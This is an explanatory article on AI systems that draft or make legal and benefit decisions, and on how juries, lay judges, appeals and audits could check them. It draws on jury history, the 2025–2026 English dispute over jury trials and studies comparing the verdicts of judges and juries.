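# Juries, lay judges and appeals as human checks on AI adjudicators

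## What is an AI adjudicator, and where can a human check it?

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a legal dispute or claim, or drafts the decision for a human to issue. Courts and government agencies in several countries now use such systems, usually to draft decisions and sometimes to make them. Legal systems have long placed human checks on the officials who judge. Ordinary citizens sit on juries or beside professional judges, and the losing side can often appeal to a higher body. In both law and AI governance, it is an open question whether these or similar checks could also restrain an AI adjudicator.

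### What adjudicators do

To adjudicate is to decide a single case under existing rules. Suppose Marit, who lives in an imaginary country, loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit, which goes to anyone who earned at least 150,000 kroner in the twelve months before losing work. The adjudicator, whether a person or an AI system, has to find out how much Marit earned and when, apply the rule to those facts, give reasons that she can read and dispute, and issue an order. Unlike advice, the order is backed by the state. When a court orders a debtor to pay, officials can take the money from the debtor's wages or bank account. When an agency refuses Marit's claim, she doesn't get the benefit, whatever she thinks of the reasoning.

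Courts and administrative bodies share this work. A court is independent of the parties, usually hears both sides, and may deal with anything from a murder charge to an unpaid invoice. An administrative body is a government agency or tribunal that decides individual claims, such as those about benefits, tax or immigration. An agency often runs the scheme it adjudicates, so the office that would pay Marit also makes the first decision on whether she qualifies, and a court gets involved only later, if at all.

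Cases also differ in how much judgment they require. Some, like Marit's earnings test, are settled by arithmetic once the inputs are known. Others require someone to decide, for example, whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth or a driver took reasonable care. The senior English judge Geoffrey Vos drew a similar line in a November 2024 speech, counting pension and benefit amounts and damages for injury and lost earnings among the "broadly mechanical decisions" where AI would probably save time and money. News Arena India's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), an opinion piece that discusses the speech, disagrees and points out that somebody has to choose which cases count as simple. A single claim can also require both arithmetic and judgment. A benefit rule may be pure arithmetic except for one input, such as whether two people live together as a couple,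 which may take a good deal of judgment.

### From research tool to full automation

AI can do a small or large part of this work. A tool that only finds statutes and earlier cases is not yet an AI adjudicator, because a person still does the deciding and writing. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, and 30% of those who answered used AI for legal research, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Far fewer used it to write or decide. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or judgments for filing, and 1.8% used it to "make decisions". Only 112 of the 502 judges replied, so 1.8% is about two people, and judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to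 answer.

A draft writer produces the text of a decision, often with a proposed outcome. Abu Dhabi put one into operation in September 2026. *Abu Dhabi Judiciary Begins Live Operation of the First Phase of Its Judicial AI Platform* (Al-Ittihad News Centre, 2026) reports that this "judicial assistant" analyses certain types of criminal case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment with citations, while the judge or prosecutor makes the final decision. The emirate plans to extend the platform in phases over 18 months, under what *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes as full human supervision. The AI Arbitrator of the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR is a draft writer for private arbitration. Specialists say such arrangements have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, change or reject the output before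 the decision takes effect.

AI systems that draft rulings differ in whether the judge decides before or after seeing the draft. News Arena India describes one of each. A court in Frankfurt tested a system named Frauke on air passengers' claims against airlines. After the judge has ruled, he or she assembles the written judgment from blocks of text that Frauke has taken from earlier rulings. Taiwan piloted a tool for drink-driving cases and for cases of aiding fraud that generates a complete ruling, including the facts, legal reasoning, citations and verdict. The judge reads this proposed ruling and can then issue it with or without changes.

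Under full automation, a decision takes effect without any human having considered the individual case. Norway's labour and welfare agency, Nav, decides some claims this way, including claims for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions. Its software collects data from the application and other sources and checks for other Nav benefits covering the same period. If no information is missing, it tests the claim against the legal criteria and produces a notice of decision. If the claimant does not qualify, the software sometimes refuses all or part of the claim and sometimes alerts a case worker instead.

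European courts do not seem to have gone as far. The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, keeps a public list of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. It classes 33 of those additions as decision support, which includes software that summarises texts as well as software that calculates sentencing and compensation scales. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. However, it relies mainly on a network of national members for its entries, so the list could be missing systems that nobody reported.

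Much of the AI used in courts makes no decisions. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares Brazil, China and the United States, separates core judicial work such as research and drafting from court management and dealings with the public. (The paper is unrelated to the Pakistani system of the same name.) A program that transcribes hearings or routes files to courtrooms does not meet the definition of an AI adjudicator because it neither issues nor drafts decisions. It can still affect a case, since a bad transcript may mislead a judge.

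### The Estonian "robot judge"

A frequently cited example of an AI judge rests on a mistaken report. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims, and other outlets repeated the story. In *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, Tangermann described a system that would analyse legal documents and reach a decision, which a human judge could then revise. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition".

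The confusion may come partly from Estonia's order for payment procedure, a fast track for creditors. When the ministry wrote its denial, about half of all civil cases went through this procedure, and the ministry planned to automate it. By March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), software was generating the orders from information that the parties supply, for money claims of up to €8,000. Creditors can enforce these orders in the same way as judgments. Among the functions that humans keep, the institute names deciding whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure the documents reach the debtor. Neither involves deciding whether the debtor owes the money. The institute calls the procedure semi-automated and says the official description does not expressly tell the parties that software helps produce the initial decision.

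Outside the courts, Estonian agencies do issue automated decisions. Estonia has no single act on the subject, so their authority comes from the separate laws that govern each field, as Nyman-Metcalf explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*.

### Four points at which a human can act

People can check an AI adjudicator by setting its rules before it handles any case, approving its decision in each case, hearing appeals afterwards, or auditing a sample of its cases. The human at each point may be a professional or a lay person, and legal systems already have several roles for lay people. A jury is a group of citizens, called for one case, who reach the verdict among themselves while a professional judge runs the trial and explains the law. A lay judge is anyone other than a professional judge who votes on verdicts, whether alone, with other lay people or with professionals. In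 a mixed court, professional and lay judges deliberate and vote together. An appeal is a request for a higher court or tribunal to re-examine a decision, which it can then reverse.

Suppose Marit earned 155,000 kroner, enough to qualify, but her employer reported the last 14,000 a month late. The income register shows only 141,000 when the software reads it, so the software refuses her claim.

The people who set the rules influenced that refusal long before Marit applied, and without knowing about her. Legislators chose the threshold of 150,000 kroner. Officials and engineers then chose which register the software would read, how recent the data had to be, and what would happen to a claim that fell just short. They could have told the system to refuse every claim below the threshold, or to send any claim within a tenth of it to a case worker. The second setting would have sent Marit's claim,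 at 141,000, to a case worker. Agencies generally leave such choices to professionals, but a panel of citizens could also consider them, for example by reading trial refusals before the system goes live and saying which ones should go to a person.

If a person had to approve each decision, a reviewer would see the proposed refusal, the register entry and Marit's application before the letter went out, and might notice that the last month's pay was missing. Australia is moving benefit decisions in this direction. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the country's employment department, DEWR, undertakes to have human decision-makers consider a job seeker's circumstances, including any risk of homelessness or experience of domestic violence, before the state cuts or cancels income support for failure to meet its conditions. The department also plans to remove automated steps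 where the law requires it. In Nav's automated schemes no one approves each decision, but a claimant has the right to have a case worker assess the application. A reviewer is normally a trained official, but an agency could give the task to a lay person or a small lay panel.

An appeal starts only if Marit objects. In Norway she would first complain to Nav's own appeals unit. Nav accepts new information until that unit has decided, so she could send in the payslip for the missing month. If the unit upheld the refusal, she could in most cases appeal to the National Insurance Court, which mainly hears disputes over Nav's decisions. According to the court's *Information about the legal framework and the procedure*, she would have six weeks from receiving the decision to appeal, and Nav would become the opposing party. She would send the appeal to Nav's unit, because the body that made the decision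 prepares the case and forwards it to the court. The way of lodging an appeal changes on 1 January 2027.

The appeal body's next step depends on the standard of review, meaning how much weight it gives to the first decision. Under fresh ("de novo") review, it would add up Marit's pay again and reach its own answer. A body that defers to the agency might ask only whether the refusal was reasonable on the information the agency had, which put her pay at 141,000, below the required 150,000. If she had instead fallen short because she spent two months nursing her father, the register would be correct and she would be objecting to the rule itself, and an appeal body may have no power to make an exception. Professional judges, lay judges or a mixed court could hear either version of the case.

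Auditors, by contrast, don't need a complaint. They draw a random sample of finished cases, decide them again by hand and compare the results. If the agency issues 20,000 automated refusals a year and late pay reports caused 1,000 of them, a random sample of 200 refusals would contain about ten such errors on average, with less than a one in 20,000 chance of containing none. Auditors can also check approved claims, which claimants have no reason to appeal if the mistake is in their favour. The auditors might be statisticians and experienced case workers, or a dozen citizens chosen by lot and given the same files. Marit's file has a one in a hundred chance of being in the sample. Otherwise, she gets her benefit only if the agency traces the sampled errors to the late reports and reopens the other 990 or so cases.

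## Why are juries and lay judges thought to check officials?

Defenders of juries usually argue that judges, prosecutors and case workers shouldn't be able to punish anyone unless a group of ordinary citizens agrees, because these officials draw their pay from the state, many hope for promotion, and they see similar cases year after year. The argument developed around criminal trials in England and the United States, so it fits a prosecution better than a benefit claim like Marit's.

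An early test came in London in 1670, when the Quakers William Penn and William Mead stood trial for unlawful assembly after Penn preached to a crowd in the street. When the jurors would not convict, the court locked them up for two nights without food or heat. They still found the men not guilty, so the court fined them and jailed those who refused to pay. One juror, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment. In Bushel's Case, Chief Justice John Vaughan ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict, because honest people can draw different conclusions from the same testimony. "A man cannot see by another's eye," he wrote. He argued that if a judge could dictate the verdict, a jury would only add delay and expense. Vaughan was defending the jurors' own judgment of the facts, not ruling that they could set the law aside, although his decision made it much safer for them to do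 so.

### The features of a jury

If officials could pick the jurors, they could pick people who would agree with them, so courts draw names by lot, usually from a list such as the electoral register. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769) became the standard account of English law, thought that even honest judges would have "an involuntary bias" towards people of their own rank. His remedy was a jury chosen by lot from the middle rank, which left out most of the population. Modern lots include more people but still leave some out. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that most US jurisdictions exclude people with a felony record, and that courts that draw only on voter lists miss everyone who hasn't registered. US lawyers can also remove some candidates without giving a reason. In death penalty cases they have removed Black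 candidates 2.5 times as often as white ones.

Jurors' careers don't depend on their verdicts. A judge who frees an unpopular defendant may lose an election or a promotion, and a case worker who approves too many claims may have to answer to a manager. The US Supreme Court relied on this kind of independence in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). Gary Duncan, a Black 19-year-old, had asked for a jury when the state accused him of slapping a white boy on the elbow. Louisiana offered juries only where the punishment could be death or hard labour, so a judge tried him without one and sentenced him to 60 days in jail. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled him to a jury, as protection against overzealous prosecutors and the "compliant, biased, or eccentric judge". It added that a trial before a judge alone is not necessarily unfair.

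Most jurors serve on one case and then leave, which is supposed to keep them from growing numb. G. K. Chesterton, who wrote "The Twelve Men" (1909) after serving on a jury, thought the trouble with legal officials, even the best of them, was that "they have got used to it". They see the usual defendant in the usual place instead of the particular person a juror sees. But jurors are also inexperienced. They have a week to work out how often confident eyewitnesses are wrong, which a judge may have learned from watching a hundred of them.

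Because jurors decide as a group, anyone who wants to bribe or frighten them has more people to reach. Jurors can also correct one another's memory of the evidence. Hans and colleagues point out that jurors have to give reasons to each other, though not to the public, and where the law requires unanimity, the majority has to persuade every doubter. The English judge Patrick Devlin, in *Trial by Jury* (1956), called each jury "a little parliament". He believed that a tyrant who had subdued the real Parliament would go after juries next, since no tyrant could safely leave a subject's freedom to twelve fellow citizens.

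English and American jurors usually announce only "guilty" or "not guilty", without giving reasons. If they had to justify an acquittal in writing, they would need a reason that the law accepts, and mercy often isn't one. Officials who dislike a verdict also have no written reasoning to criticize.

Finally, prosecutors in both countries cannot appeal a jury's acquittal on the ground that the jurors misjudged the evidence. Otherwise a determined government could keep appealing until it won. Defendants can still appeal against a conviction. Since 2005, English law has allowed a second trial after an acquittal for some grave crimes if new and compelling evidence appears. In most countries outside the United States, according to Hans and colleagues, both sides can appeal.

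Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, valued juries for another reason. In *Democracy in America* he described the jury as above all a political institution that gives citizens a share in governing and teaches them to judge fairly. He was unsure whether juries did the parties much good. His argument could justify jury service even if judges reached better verdicts, but it would be little consolation to someone a jury had wrongly convicted.

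Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in *Duncan*, thought that the case for juries had weakened over time. He wrote that tyrannical judges had largely disappeared, because modern judges apply laws passed by elected legislators and higher courts can correct their mistakes. If Harlan was right, elections and appeals now provide much of the protection that juries once did. But appeal judges are officials too, with much the same training and career as trial judges. They also usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, so an appeal is a better remedy when a judge has misread the law than when a judge too readily believes the police.

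### Jury nullification

Jurors who think a defendant broke the law sometimes acquit anyway because they don't want the defendant punished. Lawyers call this jury nullification, and British campaigners often prefer "jury equity". No statute grants this power. Jurors have it because a judge may not order a jury to convict (the House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Wang* in 2005), jurors don't have to explain their verdict, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal.

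Juries can refuse to apply a law when they think the result would be unjust, a practice called nullification. Blackstone described juries committing "pious perjury" by valuing stolen goods at under twelve pence, whatever they were worth, to spare the thief from hanging. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge's account of the law left him almost no defence. Nullification is a remedy for formalism, which means applying the letter of a rule without regard to circumstances it leaves out. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and a jury can make an exception for one defendant without changing the law for everyone else.

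Campaigners sometimes overstate how well juries protect people from unjust laws. The Jury Alliance's *No Juries, No Justice* says that no jury will convict anyone under an unjust law. But a London jury convicted Oscar Wilde in 1895 under a law against sex between men, and juries convicted many others too.

Juries have also used their freedom to protect people who committed racist violence. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. A few months later both men described the killing in a paid magazine interview, but the state could not try them for the murder again. Since juries give no reasons, outsiders can't always tell whether jurors thought such defendants were guilty and freed them anyway or were too prejudiced to weigh the evidence.

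Defenders reply that the fault lay in jury selection, because officials had kept Black citizens off Southern juries. That is partly right. If jurors had been drawn fairly at random and required to be unanimous, a single juror could have blocked the acquittal and left the state free to hold a new trial. But a fair draw in a prejudiced town still produces mostly prejudiced jurors. A judge from the same town might have been no better, as Gary Duncan's case suggests. Nullification gives jurors the power to make exceptions, and whether those exceptions are merciful or vicious depends on who is on the jury.

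### Sutherland's "kill switch"

The British advertising executive Rory Sutherland (2026), in *The speed-camera approach to government*, applied the argument to automation. He begins with driving in London, where a driver who did nothing egregious could once expect no contact with the police. Now drivers have to watch constantly for small infractions, each of which brings a fine regardless of context, and it is almost impossible to get a bad decision reversed.

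Sutherland blames a feedback loop between technology and bureaucracy for making compliance and consistency count for more than good outcomes. Technology cuts costs only if an organisation first turns its decisions into formulas, and bureaucrats defend their authority by pretending that formal procedures can settle every case without regard to context.

Sutherland next draws on the writer Dan Davies, who regards any bureaucracy as a form of artificial intelligence. Sane and well-meaning people can each follow a procedure correctly and together produce a result that defies common sense. Sutherland quotes the management theorist Stafford Beer to explain why their good intentions don't help: "the purpose of a system is what it does". On this view, AI only speeds up a kind of decision-making that governments adopted long ago.

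A jury is a second line of defence, or in AI terms a "kill switch". Sutherland argues that juries have two advantages over officials. A controversial verdict can't hurt a juror's career, and a jury doesn't have to explain its reasoning. He considers the second more important, because nobody should have to justify pressing a kill switch. He concludes that as decision-making becomes more automated, "we should perhaps be adding juries to the system, not removing them".

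Of the arguments for using juries to check officials, the one about formalism applies best to AI. An official and a program that both follow rules strictly can fine a man who was speeding to a hospital, and a jury can refuse to go along with it. The argument about careers applies to the officials who configure the software rather than to the software itself. They hope for promotion and have budgets to meet, so a jury might still be a useful check on them.

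Other parts of the comparison are weaker. English juries don't hear disputes over speeding or parking fines, so Sutherland's examples come from an area where juries would be new, and he doesn't say how the state could find enough jurors. An acquittal also stops only one case. The camera keeps fining other drivers, and if the jurors give no reasons, nobody learns whether they objected to the camera, the speed limit or the size of the fine. A long run of acquittals can still make jurors' objections clear. In 1830 English bankers petitioned Parliament to stop hanging forgers, partly because juries were so reluctant to convict them.

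Juries are also of little use as a check when jurors can't tell that something has gone wrong. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, of stealing money that the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed as missing. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021 because Horizon was unreliable. The jurors had no career to protect and didn't have to give reasons, but they didn't know about the faults. Flora Page KC, a barrister who acted for wrongly accused subpostmasters, still defends juries. According to RollOnFriday, she resigned from the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers, to campaign against the government's plan to curb juries.

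### How lay judges in mixed courts differ

Hans and colleagues find that almost two-thirds of the world's countries let lay people decide at least some criminal cases. Most countries that involve citizens in trials do not use an English or American jury. Hans and colleagues distinguish juries, mixed courts, lay magistrates, who decide cases alone or in small groups, and lay courts, which usually sit outside the official system under community leaders. Rwanda adapted its village gacaca courts to deal with the 1994 genocide, and they had tried about 1.9 million cases by the time they closed in 2012. Some of their judges had not finished primary school, and the authorities removed about 35% of the judges for ineffectiveness, corruption or involvement in the genocide.

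The features that defenders praise in a jury don't always come together, as a comparison of four bodies shows.

| Body | How people join | Length of service | Professionals in the room | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or American jury | By lot | Usually one trial | None | None |
| Japanese mixed court | By lot from the voter roll | One trial | Three judges with six citizens | Written |
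| German mixed court | From lists that, in practice, political parties propose | Several years | One or more judges | Written |
| English lay magistrates | They volunteer, and officials select | Often many years | A legal adviser without a vote | Brief, for convictions |

In a mixed court, lay judges deliberate with professional judges who know the law, and often the case file, far better than they do. The professionals can correct a misunderstanding of the law before it affects the verdict, and the lay judges can ask why the court always does things a certain way. But Hans and colleagues report that the professionals often dominate. Voting rules can limit lay judges further. In Japan, where lay and professional judges decide jointly on both conviction and sentence, as the House of Lords Library explains, a majority must include at least one professional judge. In South Korea, juries only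 advise the judges, who make the final decision.

Selection can weaken independence too. German courts tend to reappoint lay judges who take their duties seriously and whose background resembles a judge's. Hans and colleagues note that, as a result, too many lay judges are older male civil servants. A lay judge who hopes for another term also has a slight career interest, which a juror lacks.

Lay judges find it harder to show mercy when their court must give written reasons. Suppose the citizens on a mixed court feel sorry for a woman who clearly stole baby food and want to acquit her. A professional judge, who may have voted to convict, then has to draft a legal justification for the acquittal, and in most such systems the prosecutor can appeal. The lay judges can still reject weak evidence, but they have much less freedom to nullify, which means acquitting someone despite clear proof of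 guilt.

However, jurors' silence about their deliberations can hide prejudice. After a trial in Colorado, two jurors told the defence lawyer that a third had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. The state courts refused to consider this because the law generally bars using jurors' accounts of their deliberations to overturn a verdict. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the US Supreme Court made an exception for clear statements of racial bias. The exception helps only if a juror says something openly racist and another juror reports it.

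In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the defendant and the public must be able to understand a jury's verdict, although the jury need not give reasons for it. Several countries go further. Spanish jurors write an explanation with the help of a legally trained clerk, and Russian jurors answer detailed questions. Norway replaced its all-lay juries, which delivered their last verdict in 2019, with mixed courts whose professional judges can write the judgment.

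Reasons for a decision give an appeal court something to test, although they don't prevent bias, since a prejudiced judge can still write a respectable judgment. The argument for not giving reasons is much stronger for acquittals than for convictions, because it rests on the freedom to show mercy, which nobody needs in order to punish. The procedural rules for English magistrates already roughly follow this distinction, requiring them to explain a conviction but only permitting them to explain an acquittal.

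### Cases that no jury hears

Most defendants never face a jury. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. Hans and colleagues cite a 2005 figure that lay and professional magistrates handle about 98% of criminal cases in England and Wales. Juries may still influence cases they never hear, because a prosecutor who expects a jury to balk at a charge may drop it or offer a better deal. That influence is weaker if defendants are afraid to go to trial, as American defendants have reason to be, since those convicted at trial risk a much heavier sentence than those who plead guilty.

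People who want something from the state need more than a jury that can block its decisions. An acquittal protects a defendant by leaving things as they were, but when the software refuses Marit's claim, that leaves her with no money. A jury that could only press Sutherland's kill switch would be no use to her, because stopping the software would still leave her unpaid. She needs a body that can find out what she earned and order the agency to pay.

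Lay people can decide claims against an agency if the law gives them the power. Austria's labour courts seat a professional judge beside one lay judge who represents employers and another who represents employees, and lay magistrates decide civil claims in about 20 countries besides England and Wales. Lay people in this role act more like an appeal tribunal than like Bushel's jury. They can't simply refuse to cooperate with the state, and the agency will expect reasons if they order it to spend money. Jurors' freedom to give no reasons and the finality of an acquittal therefore help a claimant much less than they help a defendant. Claimants could still benefit from having lay people who are chosen by lot, decide as a group and have no career at stake.

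### The English dispute of 2025 and 2026

Sutherland wrote his column during a dispute over how many defendants should have a jury. In England and Wales, magistrates try minor offences and the Crown Court tries the most serious ones with a jury. Offences in between, such as theft, are called "either-way" because either court can try them. A defendant charged with one of these can insist on a jury, which lawyers call the right to elect.

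Ministers wanted to reduce the Crown Court's backlog, which stood at nearly 81,000 cases in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). That was about twice as many as before the pandemic, according to Anderson's *Court reform and the future of jury trials* (2026). Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge whom the government had asked to review the criminal courts, recommended in July 2025 that a mixed court of a judge and two magistrates replace the jury in cases likely to bring three years in prison or less. The government instead proposed that a judge sit alone in a new "bench division" of the Crown Court. It also planned to abolish defendants' right to elect jury trial. On 7 January 2026, ten days before the date of Sutherland's column, the Commons voted down an opposition motion against the plan, according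 to Solicitor News' *MPs reject bid to block jury trial changes* (2026).

The government's case rested on delay. David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, told MPs that victims were worn down and giving up, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Courts and Tribunals Bill*. A peer disputed the scale of the problem in a Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Restriction of Jury Trials*, challenging the government's figure of about 60% of victims dropping out and citing a prosecution service figure of 8% for rape complainants who withdraw because of delay. The two figures measure different things. The 60% figure covers the whole period from the decision to report the offence until the end of the case, so it can include people who dropped out long before any wait for a courtroom.

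Judge-alone trials are probably quicker. Ian Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, expected "enormous" time savings, and Ontario's attorney general said the province's data showed such trials were faster, according to Hansard (2026). It is less clear how much they would have shortened the queue. The Commons Justice Committee wanted firmer evidence of the time savings, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the reforms depended on uncertain assumptions, according to New Law Journal. Defendants also had the right to elect a jury trial before the pandemic, when the queue was half as long, so that right alone can't explain the growth.

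Opponents made the constitutional argument. Siân Berry, a Green MP, told the committee examining the Bill that the government, in its own impact assessment, expected the number of jury trials to fall by half, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Two days later, in Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), she argued that abolishing the right to elect would effectively abolish jury equity. At the same sitting, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, maintained that natural justice means impartiality, freedom from bias and a fair process, and that magistrates' courts already guarantee all three. Sackman and Berry were partly addressing different questions, since a judge can be impartial and follow a fair process but still have no power to acquit out of mercy.

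Impartiality is also partly a matter of perception. In 2022, 26% of Black defendants chose Crown Court trial, against 15% of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations*. The Justice Committee warned that ending this choice could deepen mistrust. Black defendants may have more faith in juries than in magistrates, or less to lose by waiting, but the figures don't show whether juries treat them better.

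On 4 October 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* announced that the government would scrap the bench division, and the new Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, said he had "heard the strength of feeling". In its reply to the Justice Committee, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*, the government promised an amendment to remove the division from the Bill. It did not say that judge-alone trials would have been unfair or slow.

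Much of the original plan remained. JUSTICE's *Government's Criminal Court Reforms*, by a law reform charity that opposes the changes, lists four restrictions still in the Bill in November:

- Defendants would lose the right to elect for every either-way offence. Leveson had recommended this only for offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less.
- Magistrates could impose up to 18 or 24 months in prison, instead of 12.
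- People whom magistrates convict would need permission to appeal to the Crown Court, where they now have an automatic right.
- Judges would sit alone in technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases.

Jury trials would therefore still become rarer, though the people replacing jurors would often be lay people too. Under the Bill, a woman accused of shoplifting could no longer insist on a jury of twelve citizens drawn by lot. If the magistrates kept her case, two or three trained volunteers might try it, or a professional district judge might do so alone. Her right to appeal would also narrow. The Crown Court now automatically hears such a case again in full on appeal, but JUSTICE explains that it would then consider only the issues on which it had given permission.

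The plan also needs many more volunteer magistrates. England and Wales had about 15,000 in 2025, and the government wants 21,000 by 2029. The Justice Committee called that target "unrealistic". The ministry replied that it had appointed 655 between April and June 2026, up from 384 in the same months of 2025.

In 2000 the House of Lords voted 184 to 88 against an earlier bill to end the right to elect a jury, its second rejection of the idea, The Independent reported at the time. The present Bill has got further, completing its Commons stages on 13 October and reaching its report stage in the Lords on 1 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page. At the start of December 2026 it was not yet law, and defendants could still elect a jury.

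## Do juries and lay judges decide differently from professional judges?

Juries usually reach the verdict the judge would have, and when they don't, they are usually more lenient. Lay judges who deliberate with professionals rarely outvote them. If lay people never changed an outcome, they could protect defendants only indirectly, by making officials more careful about the cases they bring.

### American judges and juries

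In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided the cases that juries had decided in their courtrooms. Their book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005) repeated part of the work with 318 trials for serious crimes in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. They asked judges to record their own verdict before the jury announced one, and also surveyed the jurors and lawyers. Their results were very similar to Kalven and Zeisel's, even though the trials took place almost 50 years apart.

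| Share of trials | Kalven and Zeisel (1950s) | Eisenberg and colleagues (2000–2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

(Both sets of figures count a jury that could not agree as half a conviction and half an acquittal.)

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. *Jury Systems Around the World* (Hans, 2008) reports agreement rates of about 64% to 80% across five decades of American studies.

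Those rates make juries look more redundant than they are. Kalven and Zeisel's judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and the juries convicted 67%, so they would have agreed 61% of the time even if each had decided at random at those rates. Most of the disagreements were over defendants whom the juries acquitted, and the judges would have convicted 19 of every 33 of them. If the judges had decided alone and done what they wrote on the questionnaire, about 16 more defendants in every 100 would have been convicted, or 13 more in the later trials. However, the judges might have hesitated more if their decisions had been real.

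Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors demanded more proof than judges, weighed some evidence differently, and sometimes felt sympathy for the defendant or disliked the law. They believed these feelings affected the verdict mainly in close cases. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, describe this as the idea that doubtful evidence "liberates" jurors to consider values outside the law.

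Eisenberg and colleagues could test part of this explanation because judges and jurors had rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. When the judge rated the evidence 4, judges would have convicted in about 65% of cases and juries convicted in about half. At 5, judges would have convicted in over 90% of cases and juries convicted in nearly 80%. Disagreement was no more common in complicated cases, which counts against the theory that jurors acquit because they are confused. Jurors seem instead to follow the evidence much as judges do but want more of it before they convict.

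Juries were not more lenient in every kind of case. In the 26 cases where judges thought the evidence weak, juries convicted five people whom the judge would have acquitted and acquitted nobody whom the judge would have convicted. Results also varied by city. In Washington, juries acquitted 25 defendants whom judges would have convicted and convicted only two whom judges would have acquitted. In Phoenix the numbers were three and six, too few to show that juries there were harsher. Judges and juries agreed in 88% of cases in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Some of that variation may come from the cases rather than the jurors, since prosecutors and defence lawyers in each city decide which cases to settle.

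Evidence from outside American criminal courts is more limited. Hans reports that judges and juries in American civil cases agree about as often as in criminal cases, but neither tends to favour plaintiffs or defendants more than the other does. In a 1970s study of London and Birmingham, English judges questioned acquittals more often than convictions. In South Korea, juries are advisory, so both the jury and the judge reach a real decision in the same case. Hans and colleagues describe agreement between them as substantial, although the judge knows the jury's verdict and may defer to it.

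None of these studies establishes who was right. Researchers rarely have an independent way to find out whether a defendant committed the crime, so when a jury acquits someone the judge would have convicted, the person freed may be innocent or guilty.

### Lay judges who sit with professionals

Disagreement is much harder to find in mixed courts. *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972) applied the approach of *The American Jury* to Germany by asking presiding judges about their lay colleagues. Hans and colleagues summarise the study as finding that lay judges rarely influenced verdicts on guilt and had some influence on sentences. Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, reports that Casper nevertheless concluded that German lay judges exercised independent judgment and served a purpose comparable to that of American juries.

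Lay judges themselves report more influence. Machura surveyed 151 of them at a criminal court in Bochum and 417 in Frankfurt in the late 1990s. More than 70% said that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay judges. In a survey of 301 lay judges in administrative courts, where citizens challenge government decisions, about half said the same.

Lay judges could give those answers even if they had very little influence in any one case. If lay judges changed one outcome in a hundred, one who had sat on 120 cases would have a 70% chance of having seen it happen. But over half of the Frankfurt respondents were in their first year and had probably heard far fewer cases. Either lay judges changed outcomes more often than that, perhaps mostly on sentence, or some respondents overestimated their own influence.

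In the German court that usually tries mid-level crimes, two lay judges sit with one professional judge. A conviction needs a two-thirds majority, so the two lay judges can block it together. Machura gives several reasons why they seldom do. Police, prosecutors and then a judge screen out weak cases before trial. Defendants who admit the crime still get a hearing, whereas in the United States most of them would have pleaded guilty and never faced a jury. Lay judges in criminal courts usually haven't read the case file. Most panels also talk until everyone seems to agree and never take a formal vote, so researchers have few votes to count.

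Machura lists tactics that a few outvoted professional judges have used, such as writing a judgment with obvious mistakes so that an appeal court will overturn the result. However, 80% of the lay judges in Bochum and Frankfurt rated cooperation on their last day in court as good or very good. In the administrative courts, lay judges who had read the file won arguments more often, as did those whose presiding judge gave them enough opportunity to speak.

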